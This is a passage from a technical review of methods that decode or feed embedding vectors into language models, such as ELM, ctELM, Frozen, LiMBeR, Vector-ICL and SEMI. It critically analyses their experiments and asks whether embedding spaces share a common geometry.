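4. To shift a trial's vector x, they added a multiple of the CAV and rescaled the result to length 1, the length of all the encoder's vectors: x′ = (x + αv) / ‖x + αv‖. A negative α moves the trial the other way.

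For example, let x = (0.6, 0.8), v = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. The sum x + αv is (1.1, 0.8), and dividing it by its length, 1.36, gives x′ = (0.81, 0.59). The first number has risen from 0.6 to 0.81, as intended. The second has fallen from 0.8 to 0.59, although v is zero there, because rescaling also shrinks the parts of the vector that v doesn't change. A very large α would leave almost nothing of the original trial.

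For films, Tennenholtz and colleagues trained CAVs on tags from MovieLens users, such as "funny" or "thought-provoking", and they describe the resulting directions as noisy. Funny films differ from other films in more than their humour, and a direction learned from tags can pick up those other differences.

### Lee's experiments with a text autoencoder

Mixing embeddings is an older idea than ELM. Bowman and colleagues found in 2015 that points between two sentences' embeddings could produce new sentences that blend them. Lee (2023) demonstrated several such manipulations live in a conference talk, *The Hidden Life of Embeddings*. Lee, who worked on AI at the software company Notion, had fine-tuned T5 as an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a passage into one vector of 2,048 numbers, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the passage from that vector.

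Lee found directions by comparing the average vectors of example texts. Moving the vector for a description of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* along the "shorter" direction produced a shorter description of roughly the same book, and moving it further shortened the text again. Random points around the original vector produced text on a related subject, but specific facts were lost first. The text omitted the title and gave the name Greg to a different person.

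To mix two passages, Lee joined the first half of the *Diaspora* vector to the second half of the vector for a story about a Mediterranean town. The decoder produced readable text that Lee described as a "semantic mix of both". If each vector spreads its information evenly over its coordinates, and the two have a cosine of c, the spliced vector has a cosine of about (1 + c)/2 with each of them. For c = 0.6, that is 0.8, so the decoder still receives a vector close to both originals, which makes the result less surprising. In *Bottleneck T5 Text Autoencoder*, Willison describes a public version of Lee's model that uses vectors of 1,024 numbers and lets users combine two sentences in a similar way.

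Sentence embeddings can also be combined by a learned module instead of a fixed rule such as averaging or splicing. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* describes a module that takes two sentence embeddings and outputs an embedding of their shared content. Its training objective includes a term that pushes the output towards vectors the autoencoder could have produced.

Lee also built a linear adapter that mapped vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 encoder into the autoencoder's own space. Given only the OpenAI vector, the decoder recovered the general topic, the title *Diaspora* and sometimes roughly the author's name. The linear map was the only new part, so this is some evidence that the two spaces have similar layouts. However, both encoders had learned from text, and a few examples in a talk aren't enough to establish a success rate.

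Finally, Lee edited a photograph of himself by changing its CLIP vector. Subtracting the vector for "a smiling man" and adding the one for "a very sad, crying man" made the generated portraits look sad. Adding the vector for a photograph of a beach did not make a beach appear in the generated images.

### Films averaged with "Forrest Gump"

Tennenholtz and colleagues paired *Forrest Gump* (1994) with films from the training set and averaged the embeddings of each pair. They gave ELM each midpoint and asked for seven kinds of text, including a summary, reviews and a pitch. For comparison, they gave PaLM 2-L and GPT-4 the titles of the two films and asked for the same kinds of text about "an interpolation" of them. ELM's semantic consistency was much higher. It also did better with averages of two users, for which the other models had to combine the users' written profiles.

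The comparison was bound to favour ELM, which had been trained on vectors from the encoder that did the scoring. PaLM 2-L and GPT-4 were not given the vector, and the phrase "in the same embedding space" in their prompt did not describe that space. For films, their only guide was one example, written by ELM. GPT-4 could have written an excellent blend of two plots and still scored badly because the encoder placed its writing style elsewhere in the space. The result does show that asking an ordinary language model to mix two films is a poor substitute for decoding the vector between them.

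In one published sample, ELM listed five strengths of a fictitious film at the midpoint between *Inglourious Basterds*, a violent war film, and *Forrest Gump*. One was "a gripping, suspenseful thriller about a man with a low IQ", and another was the film's anti-war message. The other three praised the acting, the cinematography and the story in terms that would suit almost any film.

For *I, Robot* and *Forrest Gump*, ELM generated a plot about a gentle, mentally disabled man in South Carolina who repairs a robot from a crashed spaceship and hides it from a government agent. The plot plainly mixes the two films, but the hero is named Charlie Baileygates, after the main character of a third film, the comedy *Me, Myself & Irene*. The premise seems to have come from the vector, and the rest from films in the language model's training data.

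ELM had also been trained to blend two films, using their separate vectors to write the plot of a film between them. On held-out examples, raters gave these plots 0.85 for consistency with the two original plots. Comparing them with plots written from the average of the same two vectors would show how much information averaging loses.

Tennenholtz and colleagues then varied t. Consistency stayed high along the whole line but tended to be lowest at points far from both films. They had expected this because the vectors of real films may lie on a curved surface, and a straight line between two points on such a surface leaves it. Vectors of length 1, for example, form a sphere, and if two of them have a cosine of 0.6, their midpoint has a length of only 0.89. Rescaling corrects the length, but the direction may still be one that no real film would have.

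### What a high score for a midpoint means

ctELM's semantic consistency fell from 0.87 on real abstracts to 0.83 when it wrote abstracts from the averages of random pairs. For plain-language summaries, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.77. The Yale group sees the small drop as a sign that the system copes well with new vectors. But a text can score highly against a midpoint while describing only one of the two trials.

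Let u and v be vectors of length 1 with cosine c. The midpoint has the same direction as u + v, whose squared length is 1 + 1 + 2c. The dot product of u with u + v is 1 + c. The cosine between one parent and the midpoint is therefore

(1 + c) / √(2(1 + c)) = √((1 + c)/2)

For c = 0.6, this is √0.8, or 0.89. A program that ignored the second trial and copied out the first would beat ctELM.

ctELM's descriptions of real trials aren't perfect copies, so a fairer comparison is with an imperfect description of one parent. If a text's embedding has cosines a and b with the two parents, its consistency with the midpoint is

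(a + b) / √(2(1 + c))

The third column of the table below assumes a text that matches one parent as well as ctELM usually does (a = 0.87) and resembles the other only as much as the parents resemble each other (b = c). The last column assumes a trial that resembles each parent only as much as the parents resemble each other.

| Cosine between the parents | Exact copy of one parent | Usual ctELM description of one parent | Unrelated trial |
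|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

If two random trials typically have a cosine of 0.6, a version of ctELM that used only one parent would score 0.82, almost the same as ctELM's 0.83. If the typical cosine is 0.4, that version would score 0.76, and ctELM's score would be real evidence that both parents contribute. *ctELM* doesn't report the typical cosine, but all the abstracts describe randomised trials in much the same format, which would tend to make it high.

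The last column also shows that midpoints are easier targets than real trials. At a cosine of 0.6, an unrelated trial scores 0.67 against the midpoint but 0.6 against either parent, because averaging cancels some of what is specific to each parent and keeps what trials have in common. This may be why Gemma 3 1B, the weakest language model in the Yale group's comparison, did slightly better on averages (0.77) than on real trials (0.76).

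Semantic consistency depends on the sum of a and b, so it does not show how that sum is split between the parents. Reporting the two cosines separately would be a simple improvement. At c = 0.6, a text exactly at the midpoint would have a cosine of 0.89 with each parent, while a copy of one parent would have cosines of 1 and 0.6.

In a stronger test, a judge would read the generated text, be told one parent, and choose the other from ten trials on similar subjects. Guessing would succeed one time in ten. If judges did much better than that for both parents, the text would have to contain information from both. The researchers should also compare the text with the real trial nearest to the midpoint, since the system may have described a third trial that already exists.

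The Yale group published three examples with both parents, and all three look like mixtures:

| One parent | Other parent | Text from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy to prevent depression in teenagers | Patients who left a trial of hypertension care | Cognitive behavioural therapy for medication use and depression in people with hypertension |
| Melatonin for irritable bowel syndrome | Which patients with schizophrenia respond to clozapine | Whether people with irritable bowel syndrome respond better to an antidepressant if they have depressive symptoms |
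| Effects of spinal morphine and sufentanil on the bladder | Ways of managing indigestion | Diamorphine for constipation |

The second example is the most impressive because it takes the illness from one parent and the type of question from the other, and replaces both drugs with one that suits the new combination. The third combines an opioid with a digestive complaint, which makes no medical sense because opioids cause constipation, and no doctor would expect diamorphine to relieve the complaint.

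### Can experts tell the difference?

To find out whether such trials are plausible, the Yale group asked two medically qualified experts, both co-authors on the paper, to pick the real abstract from pairs of one real and one generated. The real abstract was chosen at random and was not a parent of the generated one. Experts who could not tell the two apart would pick the generated abstract half the time, so the ceiling for its score is in effect 50%, as in the test with GPT-4o as the judge.

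| System | Vectors | Expert 1 fooled | Expert 2 fooled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ctELM | averages of two trials | 48% | 40% | 44% |
| Vec2Text, section by section, further trained | real trials | 0% | 4% | 2% |

Each expert judged 25 pairs per system, so ctELM's 44% is 22 pairs out of 50. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 58%. Vec2Text was given the easier task of describing real trials, because its section-by-section method doesn't allow direct averaging, but it still fooled an expert only once.

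Vec2Text is a weak baseline here, though, because a reader could spot its garbled text without medical training. The experiment also lacks a condition in which Llama-3.1-8B writes a trial abstract with no vector. If those abstracts also fooled experts 44% of the time, the result would not be evidence about averaged vectors.

The group's larger experiment, with GPT-4o as the judge, suggests that plausibility depends mainly on the language model and very little on whether the vector is real or fictitious. ctELM's success rate was 39% with real trials' vectors and 40% with averages. With Gemma 3 4B in place of Llama, the rates were 31% and 29%, and with Gemma 3 1B they were 12% and 13%.

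The Yale group concludes that ctELM has learned the range of plausible trials, but the same figures would fit the prior explanation, in which Llama writes a believable abstract whatever vector it receives. The expert test measures whether the output resembles a clinical trial. A separate test would have to show that the output describes the trial at that point in the embedding space.

### Shifting films, users and trials

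Shifts along a CAV are better suited to that purpose, because each shift should change the text in a specific way. For films, Tennenholtz and colleagues measured only semantic consistency, which generally fell as they moved further along a direction. They expected larger errors outside the region of real films.

Shifting users' vectors had the opposite effect. The team moved the vectors towards a taste for some attribute, had ELM write profiles from them, and measured how well the profiles predicted the rating model's ranking of films. The predictions improved as the shifts grew larger. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest that the users' preferences had become more extreme and so easier to predict, like those of someone who cares about almost nothing except whether a film is funny.

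The arithmetic of the rating model supports this. Its predictions are dot products, so after a shift the prediction for a user u and a film m is

(u + αv)·m = u·m + α(v·m)

The first term is the user's own taste, and the second depends only on the film and the direction. Suppose a user's predicted scores are 4 for a war drama and 3 for a comedy, and v·m is −0.5 for the drama and 0.5 for the comedy. At α = 2, the scores are 3 and 4. At α = 10, they are −1 and 8. For a large enough α, every user has practically the same ranking, with the funniest films at the top. A profile containing only "likes funny films" would then predict that ranking well. The rising score shows that ELM can express the direction, but ELM could achieve it without keeping anything about the individual.

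One published example suggests that a shifted vector may keep little of the original profile. That profile, written by PaLM 2-L, describes a fan of dark foreign films who dislikes comedies. After a shift towards funny films, ELM's profile describes someone who likes films with "a lot of humor" and dislikes films that are too dark. It no longer mentions foreign films.

Some of those changes may not be due to the shift. The fair comparison would be with ELM's own profile of the same user before the shift, which might also have left out the foreign films. These profiles often mention a liking for humour, so ELM might have included it without the shift.

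The Yale group's test is more convincing because it counted outcomes across many trials. They shifted the embeddings of groups of 50 single-sex trials along the sex direction, had ctELM write an abstract from each shifted embedding, and used GPT-4o to record the participants' sex. As the size of the shift, α, grew in either direction, more of the abstracts changed, until at about 1 or −1 all of them described trials of the opposite sex. Smaller shifts produced a mixture of trials that were men-only, were women-only, included both sexes or didn't specify.

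A second CAV, trained on matched abstracts about children and older adults, changed the participants' ages in the same way. Intermediate shifts produced some participants of intermediate age, as well as some children and some older adults. Semantic consistency with the shifted vectors stayed fairly high but dropped somewhat when the shift was strong enough to change the ages completely. At half that strength, GPT-4o mistook the abstracts for real ones as often as it did without any shift.

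The prior alone cannot explain this, because the text changed in the predicted way when the prompt stayed the same and only the vector changed. ctELM must be extracting sex and age from its input, consistently enough that a direction found with 100 abstracts works on others.

The experiment doesn't show whether the rest of the trial stayed the same. If the CAV has length 1 and is roughly perpendicular to the trial's vector, a shift with α = 1 turns the vector by a large angle, 45 degrees, leaving a cosine of 0.71 with the original. The drug or the disease could have changed along with the participants, and the reported measurements would not detect this. The Yale group could check by having GPT-4o extract the condition and treatment as well.

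The result also doesn't rule out the other two explanations. The direction is in the encoder's space, so it shows how that encoder arranges trials but is little evidence of how Llama arranges its token embeddings. A flexible decoder that had learned to read sex and age from real trials would also respond to the shifts.

### Writing towards a target without decoding it

The team that built ELM later tried another way of describing things that don't exist. Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding-Aligned Language Models*, point out that the best-looking point in an embedding space may be "off-manifold", meaning that no real entity could have that vector. Asking a decoder to describe it would then have no right answer. One precaution is to search only within a small distance of real films. Their own system, EAGLE, avoids the problem by changing the text instead of the vector:

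1. It begins with the description of a real film.
2. A small language model, Gemini Nano-2, proposes a change, such as a new twist or a different ending.
3. A much larger one, Gemini Ultra, rewrites the description accordingly. After five rounds, an encoder converts the final text into a vector.
4. A formula scores the vector, and reinforcement learning trains the small model to propose changes that lead to higher scores.

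In the tests, the score was a particular user's predicted rating of the film plus a bonus for being far from the three existing films nearest to it. The aim was to find a film that the user would like and that nobody had made.

For comparison, the team trained an ELM to describe films from their rating-based vectors, searched near each film for the vector with the best score, and had the ELM describe that vector. Then 124 raters compared the new films with the originals. The table shows how often they preferred the new film, first for a user whose profile they had read and then for themselves.

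| Method | Score from the formula | Preferred for the user | Preferred for the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM, from the best nearby vector | 0.57 | 31% | 37% |
| Edits chosen without regard to the score | 0.49 | 59% | 62% |
| EAGLE, best version | 0.74 | 76% | 74% |

Most raters judged ELM's films worse than the originals. Raters also clearly preferred untargeted edits to ELM's films, even though the formula ranked ELM's films higher. Embedding-space scores and human judgements can evidently differ even more for fictitious films than for real ones.

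Tennenholtz and colleagues attribute ELM's result to limited generalisation and to leaving the region of real films. Another possible cause is that vectors made from ratings alone contain too little about the plot, which they list as a weakness of the approach. ELM may also be at a disadvantage because it writes everything from the vector, whereas EAGLE starts with a complete description of the original film. Having ELM describe the original film's vector and showing that text to the same raters would help to separate these causes. If the raters preferred the original description just as strongly, the problem would not be that the new film was fictitious.

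EAGLE has the opposite limitation. Every vector it reaches belongs to an actual text, but it can only reach vectors that some series of edits leads to. The paper suggests that combining the two methods may work best.

EAGLE's loop could also help to evaluate ELM. If the formula rewarded closeness to a chosen midpoint between two films, the loop would search for the text whose embedding comes nearest to it. At present, nobody knows how close any text can get. A cosine of 0.83 would be mediocre if the best possible were 1, but quite good if it were 0.9.

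## Experiments that keep the language model frozen

The language models in ELM and ctELM changed during training, so they may have learned to interpret film or trial vectors. A frozen model responds to each input exactly as it did before the adapter existed, so the adapter can only supply vectors that produce responses the model could already give.

A frozen language model can produce a wide range of text when given the right input. In an experiment by Kuratov and colleagues, a frozen model reproduced long passages of a book from a single vector. An adapter's success with a frozen model therefore shows that the model could already produce a suitable response, but it doesn't explain why the adapter could find the input that produces it. The embedding model and the language model may organize meanings similarly, or training may have found inputs that happen to produce the right text.

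Freezing also preserves the model's existing abilities. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) describes an audio adapter for a frozen model that turns text, images and video into embeddings. For any input without audio, the outputs match the original model's bit for bit.

### Frozen: pictures for a text-only model

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, called Frozen. The DeepMind team used a 7-billion-parameter language model pretrained only on web text. An image encoder turned each picture into two vectors, which took the place of the first two token embeddings. The team trained only the encoder, on about three million captioned pictures.

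Frozen shows how much a text-only model can do with pictures. It can't show that a separately trained vision system resembles a language model, because Frozen's encoder started from random weights and training could shape all of it to suit the language model. Although Frozen was trained only on captioning, it could answer some questions about pictures, and it improved when the prompt contained solved examples. The table gives its accuracy on a standard set of such questions.

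| Version | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model frozen | 29.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| Language model fine-tuned on the captions | 24.0% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Language model frozen, all pictures black | 26.2% | 33.5% | 33.3% |

Fine-tuning the language model made the answers worse. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute this to the number of captions, which was far smaller than the number of texts the model had learned from.

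The last row shows that much of Frozen's score can come from the language model's prior. In this version, the encoder received only black images and so could learn only a constant soft prompt, yet it reached almost nine tenths of Frozen's score. Real images added 3.3 points without examples and 4.9 points with four.

A test with invented names depended more on the pictures. The prompt showed two kinds of object labelled with nonsense words such as "dax" and "blicket", and Frozen had to name the object in a new picture. With five pictures of each kind, it was right 58.9% of the time, while a version without access to the pictures was right 45.3% of the time. With five kinds of object instead of two, Frozen scored 21.3%, compared with 20% for guessing.

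In one published example, Frozen received a picture of an aeroplane and the question of who invented it, and its answer named the Wright brothers. The training captions replace people's names with general words such as "person", so the name must have come from the language model's earlier training on text. Here the prior is useful: the vectors convey that the picture shows an aeroplane, and the model adds what it learned about aeroplanes. (The team picked the published examples by hand, after about five attempts at each.)

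### LiMBeR: a single linear map

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze both the image encoder and the language model. Their method, LiMBeR, trains one linear map from the encoder's vectors to the input space of GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. They wanted to test the similar-geometry explanation, under which a linear map should be enough.

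The experiment compared three image encoders whose training used different amounts of language. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. A ResNet, an older type of image network, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 named categories. BEIT learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, without labels or text. The caption scores in the table measure overlap with human captions and give more weight to distinctive phrases.

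| Image encoder | Captions, NoCaps | Captions, COCO | Questions, no examples | Questions, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43.9 | 54.9 | 33.3% | 40.3% |
| ResNet | 28.5 | 36.2 | 27.6% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 22.3 | 24.9% | 31.7% |
| ResNet with random weights | 5.0 | 4.8 | 25.3% | 37.4% |
| No picture | – | – | 20.6% | 37.0% |

The captions are strong evidence that image information reaches the language model. Even with BEIT, they scored about four times as high as with an untrained ResNet. A version with CLIP that also tuned the encoder and the language model scored lower on NoCaps (38.7) than the linear map alone (43.9).

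The question-answering results are much weaker evidence. With four examples in the prompt, CLIP scored only about three points above both the untrained ResNet and the baseline with no image, and BEIT scored below that baseline.

CLIP's lead over the other encoders could come from differences in design or in the number of vectors each encoder supplies per picture (144 for CLIP, 2 for the ResNet and 196 for BEIT). Merullo and colleagues did not control for the number of vectors, but they also tested a BEIT that had received further training as a classifier. It scored 45.3 on NoCaps, compared with 18.9 for the ordinary BEIT and 43.9 for CLIP. The two BEITs have the same design and supply the same number of vectors, so the category labels used in the further training must have made the difference. An encoder evidently doesn't need to be trained on whole sentences to work well with a language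 model.

The team had GPT-J caption 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal to find out what BEIT does convey. The caption named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with the ResNet, 13% with BEIT and 0.4% with the untrained ResNet. Captions that named the wrong animal tended to name a similar one. On a scale from 0 to 1, based on distance in a taxonomy of word meanings, the named animal scored about 0.8 against the true one for all three trained encoders. Any two animals share part of that taxonomy, so 0.8 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. But the confused animals also shared many listed properties, such as stripes or a jungle habitat, and BEIT did about as well on this as the other two.

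Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT passes on coarse perceptual information, such as "small, furry, lives in woods", but seldom the distinctions that words make, such as that between a squirrel and a rabbit. They also warn of "LM runoff", in which a model that correctly writes "the beach" may go on to mention a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text. The caption then seems to reflect more of the picture than it does.

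### Vector-ICL: vectors as solved examples

In-context learning means giving a language model a few solved examples in the prompt, from which it works out the task. Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-ICL*, replaced the text of each example with a single vector. A prompt then reads "[vector 1]'s sentiment is positive. [vector 2]'s sentiment is negative. [vector 3]'s sentiment is", and the model supplies the next word. The team used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all frozen, and trained the adapter in one or two stages:

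1. In pretraining, they cut passages from Wikipedia in two at the end of a sentence. An encoder compressed the first part into one vector, and the adapter learned to map it so that the language model could predict the second part.
2. In optional fine-tuning, they trained the adapter further on a particular task, such as labelling the sentiment of film reviews.

The table compares the results with ordinary text examples and with a soft prompt trained for the task. The first five rows show accuracy in classifying texts by sentiment or emotion, and the last two show overlap with reference summaries.

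| Dataset | Vectors, pretraining only | Text examples | Soft prompt | Vectors, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 80.6 | 87.3 | 93.2 | 88.8 |
| SST2 | 78.9 | 91.7 | 96.2 | 98.2 |
| IMDB | 95.0 | 93.5 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Emotion | 41.2 | 55.2 | 74.2 | 85.2 |
| Financial Phrasebank | 60.7 | 71.8 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| XSum | 15.3 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 20.1 |
| XLSum | 15.9 | 19.4 | 12.7 | 20.5 |

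When the adapter was fine-tuned, vectors beat text examples on all seven datasets. But the fine-tuned adapter had training data for each task, while the text baseline had only the few examples in the prompt. The soft prompt is a fairer comparison, and the fine-tuned adapter beat it on six of the seven datasets.

Even so, a fine-tuned adapter may do the classification itself. It could learn to send every positive review towards an input that makes the language model write "positive", and likewise for negative ones, so that the language model does little more than output the label. A simple classifier trained directly on the encoder's vectors would show how much work was left for the language model, but Zhuang and colleagues report no such baseline for the text tasks.

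The adapter scored lower with pretraining alone, but this result is better evidence that the language model can read sentiment from a vector, because the adapter had not seen any sentiment labels. It scored below text examples on six of the seven datasets. Still, a frozen model that received one vector for each IMDB review was right 95% of the time, so it must have obtained the review's tone from the vector.

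The team also tried data that a language model rarely sees:

- **Numbers.** The model had to infer the function √x·√y from examples with ten-digit numbers. It was more accurate with vectors than with written digits, which the tokenizer splits into several tokens.
- **Brain scans.** The team reduced recordings of three people listening to stories to 200 numbers per time point. The model's reconstructions of the stories beat a baseline that used shuffled text from the training recordings.
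- **Molecules.** Vectors made from the chemical notation led to better descriptions than the notation itself, even without fine-tuning.
- **Sensor readings.** A fine-tuned adapter and a language model together beat a classifier built on the same encoder.
- **Molecular graphs.** The system predicted a chemical property better than the encoder did alone. The team had already fine-tuned the encoder to predict that property, so its vector may have contained the answer in nearly finished form.

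The number task gives the best evidence for deciding between the three explanations. Its "encoder" is a fixed code that gives each digit ten entries, with a one in the position for that digit and zeros elsewhere. In this code, 1,999,999,999 and 2,000,000,000 are as far apart as two numbers can be, since they differ in every digit. Nobody trained this code, so the success can't come from two trained systems converging on similar arrangements. The adapter learned to turn numbers into usable inputs for the model through training on reproducing and adding them, as the flexible-decoder explanation would predict.

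Linear adapters were often enough for text, while time series and graphs sometimes needed nonlinear ones. The similar-geometry explanation also predicts this, because a text encoder's embedding space should be the most similar to a language model's.

### SEMI: a new kind of data from 32 examples

If the similar-geometry explanation is right, an adapter should also need only a modest number of examples. *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models* (İnce, Martins and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number to as few as 32. Its method, SEMI, first trains one adapter on captioned images, sound and video. It then trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes a few examples of a new kind of data and generates a LoRA correction for the adapter. Finally, SEMI trains the corrected adapter on the same examples.

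SEMI keeps its language model, Llama 3.1 8B, frozen throughout. It uses LoRA, which usually modifies the language model, to change only the adapter. The table shows caption scores for satellite pictures, using three encoders whose vectors have different lengths.

| Length of the vector | SEMI, 32 examples | New adapter, 32 examples | SEMI, all examples | New adapter, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
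| 512 | 163.9 | 155.3 | 214.1 | 201.7 |
| 768 | 132.8 | 122.5 | 209.8 | 193.2 |
| 1,024 | 165.4 | 94.3 | 218.1 | 158.2 |

İnce and colleagues state that an adapter trained from scratch needs 64 times as much data to match what SEMI achieves with 32 examples. This matches the results for the encoder with the longest vectors. For the other two encoders, a new adapter trained on the same 32 examples scored within about ten points of SEMI, a gap no larger than the uncertainty in the new adapter's score.

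A new adapter can learn from 32 pictures even though their vectors span at most 32 of the space's 512 or more dimensions, which leaves the adapter's behaviour in all the other directions undetermined. The captions probably make the task easier. They are formulaic, along the lines of "This is an industrial area with many white buildings", so a system that has learned the formula and a handful of land types can score well. A test with black pictures, like the one for Frozen, would show how well a system can score with the formula alone.

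SEMI also outperformed the other methods on galaxies, motion-sensor readings and molecules. On molecules, the best competing method needed 512 examples to match SEMI's result with 32. The molecule descriptions still contained serious mistakes, even with 2,048 examples. One described a form of the neurotransmitter GABA as a glycerophospholipid, a type of fat.

The team also tested whether the adapter preserves the encoder's arrangement of meanings by comparing the pattern of similarities among the examples with the pattern among their captions' embeddings. The two patterns matched well at the encoder's output but less well after the adapter mapped the vectors into the input space. The hypernetwork's correction and the fine-tuning restored part of the match. The drop after the adapter fits poorly with the similar-geometry explanation, under which the adapter should preserve most of the arrangement.

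### Facts and opinions as vectors

A vector can also supply facts that the model lacks. *ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto, 2025) takes these facts from Wikidata, a public database that links entities by relations such as "place of birth". Its adapter compresses an entity and up to 100 of its neighbours in the database into 1 to 20 vectors, which go into the prompt just after the entity's name. The language model is the smallest GPT-2, with about 0.1 billion parameters.

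In the test, GPT-2 completed sentences about entities that had not appeared as subjects in the adapter's training data. An answer counted as correct if each of its tokens was among the model's ten most likely tokens at that position.

| System | Synthetic sentences | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 8.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-2 0.1B with the facts as text | 41.3% | 32.4% |
| GPT-2 0.1B with one vector | 28.8% | 61.1% |
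| GPT-2 0.1B with 15 vectors | 38.2% | 72.5% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 24.5% | 73.0% |
| LLaMA-2 7B with the facts as text | 72.2% | 90.6% |

On Wikipedia sentences, GPT-2 with 15 vectors nearly matched the unaided LLaMA-2 7B, which is more than 50 times larger. The written facts averaged about 130 tokens, so a single vector takes up much less space.

The comparison with written facts gives the vectors an advantage, because the adapter had trained on millions of such sentences and the text-based systems had no training for the task. The smallest GPT-2's starting score on Wikipedia is also suspiciously low. The next larger GPT-2, with 0.3 billion parameters, reached 44.2% without help, whereas the two models were less than two points apart on synthetic sentences. The smallest model may have had a general difficulty with the Wikipedia sentences that any trained soft prompt would fix. Comparing the vectors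 with a soft prompt trained on the same sentences but identical for every entity would show how much of the gain comes from facts about the entity.

ConceptFormer has one advantage over a sentiment classifier as evidence. Its adapter produces an entity's vectors without access to the rest of the sentence, so Einstein's vectors are the same whether the sentence is about his birthplace or his profession. Vectors that only triggered one answer would not be enough. To do well on different questions, the frozen model has to use the sentence to pick out the relevant fact, or at least predict it from the type of entity.

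Similar adapters can steer a model towards a person's opinions. In *On the steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (2023), a small network turns a vector for a persona into prefix vectors for a frozen language model. One network serves all personas, which works partly because people with similar vectors often hold similar opinions. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) also represents each user with a prefix, but it trains LoRA weights inside the language model as well, so its results don't measure how a frozen model would respond to those prefixes.

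### Does a linear map show that the spaces are alike?

Merullo and colleagues interpret LiMBeR's success as evidence that language and vision models learn similarly structured concepts. The argument has some merit, because a linear map can't memorise much. CLIP's vectors have 3,072 numbers, so training can freely set the map's outputs for at most 3,072 independent vectors, and those outputs determine the outputs for all other vectors. With three million training pictures, the map has to rely on regularities.

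Those regularities need not be a shared arrangement of meanings, though. Suppose that for each category k there is a direction cₖ in the encoder's space that measures how strongly a picture shows that category. Suppose also that some input vector pₖ makes the language model mention it. Then this map would produce good captions:

f(w) = (c₁·w)p₁ + (c₂·w)p₂ + … + (c_K·w)p_K

The adapter is linear, with the matrix A = p₁c₁ᵀ + … + p_Kc_Kᵀ, where each c scores the picture for one word and the matching p is the vector given to the language model for that word. A picture that scores 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat" becomes 0.9 p_dog + 0.1 p_cat. The formula doesn't require p_dog to be closer to p_cat than to p_bus, or to resemble the token embedding of "dog". Each p can be any vector that makes the language model produce the right word, and training through the model's loss can find such vectors.

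This account also fits LiMBeR's ranking of encoders. Training an encoder as a classifier makes categories easy to read from its vectors with a linear formula, and so does CLIP's training, but BEIT's does not. Merullo and colleagues trained linear classifiers directly on the encoders' vectors and found that BEIT's generally contained less fine-grained information. If BEIT gives squirrels and rabbits similar vectors, any linear map will tend to confuse them, so its wrong captions could name similar animals even without shared geometry.

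Kielian and colleagues tested LiMBeR's inference more directly, using speech. They kept both models frozen and trained a single linear layer, with a normalisation step on each side, to map the output of the Whisper-Small speech encoder into Gemma-3-4B's input space. The system got 2.98% of words wrong on clear recordings. By LiMBeR's reasoning, this would suggest that Whisper and Gemma structure their representations similarly.

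They then looked for a relation between two language models that did not depend on training through either one. They used least squares to find the matrix that maps the token embeddings of Gemma-2-2B as close as possible to those of Gemma-3-4B, then replaced Gemma-3's embeddings of the shared tokens with the mapped and rescaled ones. Gemma-3's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell only from 78.56% to 77.15%, where guessing would score about 50%. Embeddings from Qwen3-4B, another company's model, worked about as well. The mapping could not have learned a trigger, because they calculated it without running Gemma-3. This is good evidence that language models' token embeddings have a similar layout.

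If the speech adapter worked by placing sounds within that layout, the same matrix should also convert its output from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3. But across 113 configurations with maps based only on tokens or text, none of the 628,167 transcripts had a word error rate below 50%. A map trained on the speech adapter's own output worked, with a word error rate of 3.22%, but such maps usually failed on the output of an adapter for a different speech encoder. The adapters had evidently found inputs that the language model could use but that did not follow the layout of its tokens.

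More than one set of inputs worked. Kielian and colleagues trained two adapters from Whisper to Gemma-2 with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, but with different optimisers (the rules for updating the weights). The adapters had similarly low error rates (3.24% and 3.36%), yet their vectors for the same moment of sound had a median cosine similarity of only 0.61. That is well above the 0.14 for unrelated moments, so the two solutions are partly similar, but the Whisper and Gemma-2 spaces don't determine a single correct map.

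One way to rule out learned triggers is to train the adapter without running the language model. *SpeechMapper* (2026) does this for most of its training, using only the language model's table of token embeddings, and the adapter already works reasonably well on new tasks after this stage. But the adapter is a deep network that shortens and reorganises the speech before mapping it. It may do most of the speech recognition itself and output something close to ordinary words, in which case its success would not require the speech encoder's space to resemble the language model's input space.

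Researchers could run a stricter test for pictures by using least squares to fit a linear map from pictures to the token embeddings of their category names. They would leave some categories out of the fit, then ask the frozen model to name pictures from those categories. Learned triggers couldn't explain a success, because the language model would have played no part in fitting the map.

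## Where the mapped vectors land inside the language model

Adapters, often described as mapping pictures into a language model's "token space", produce vectors with the same number of dimensions as the model's token embeddings, but not necessarily close to them. The vector for a patch of a photograph that shows a clock could land next to the token embedding of "clock" or far from every token embedding, because training only requires the model to produce the right caption.

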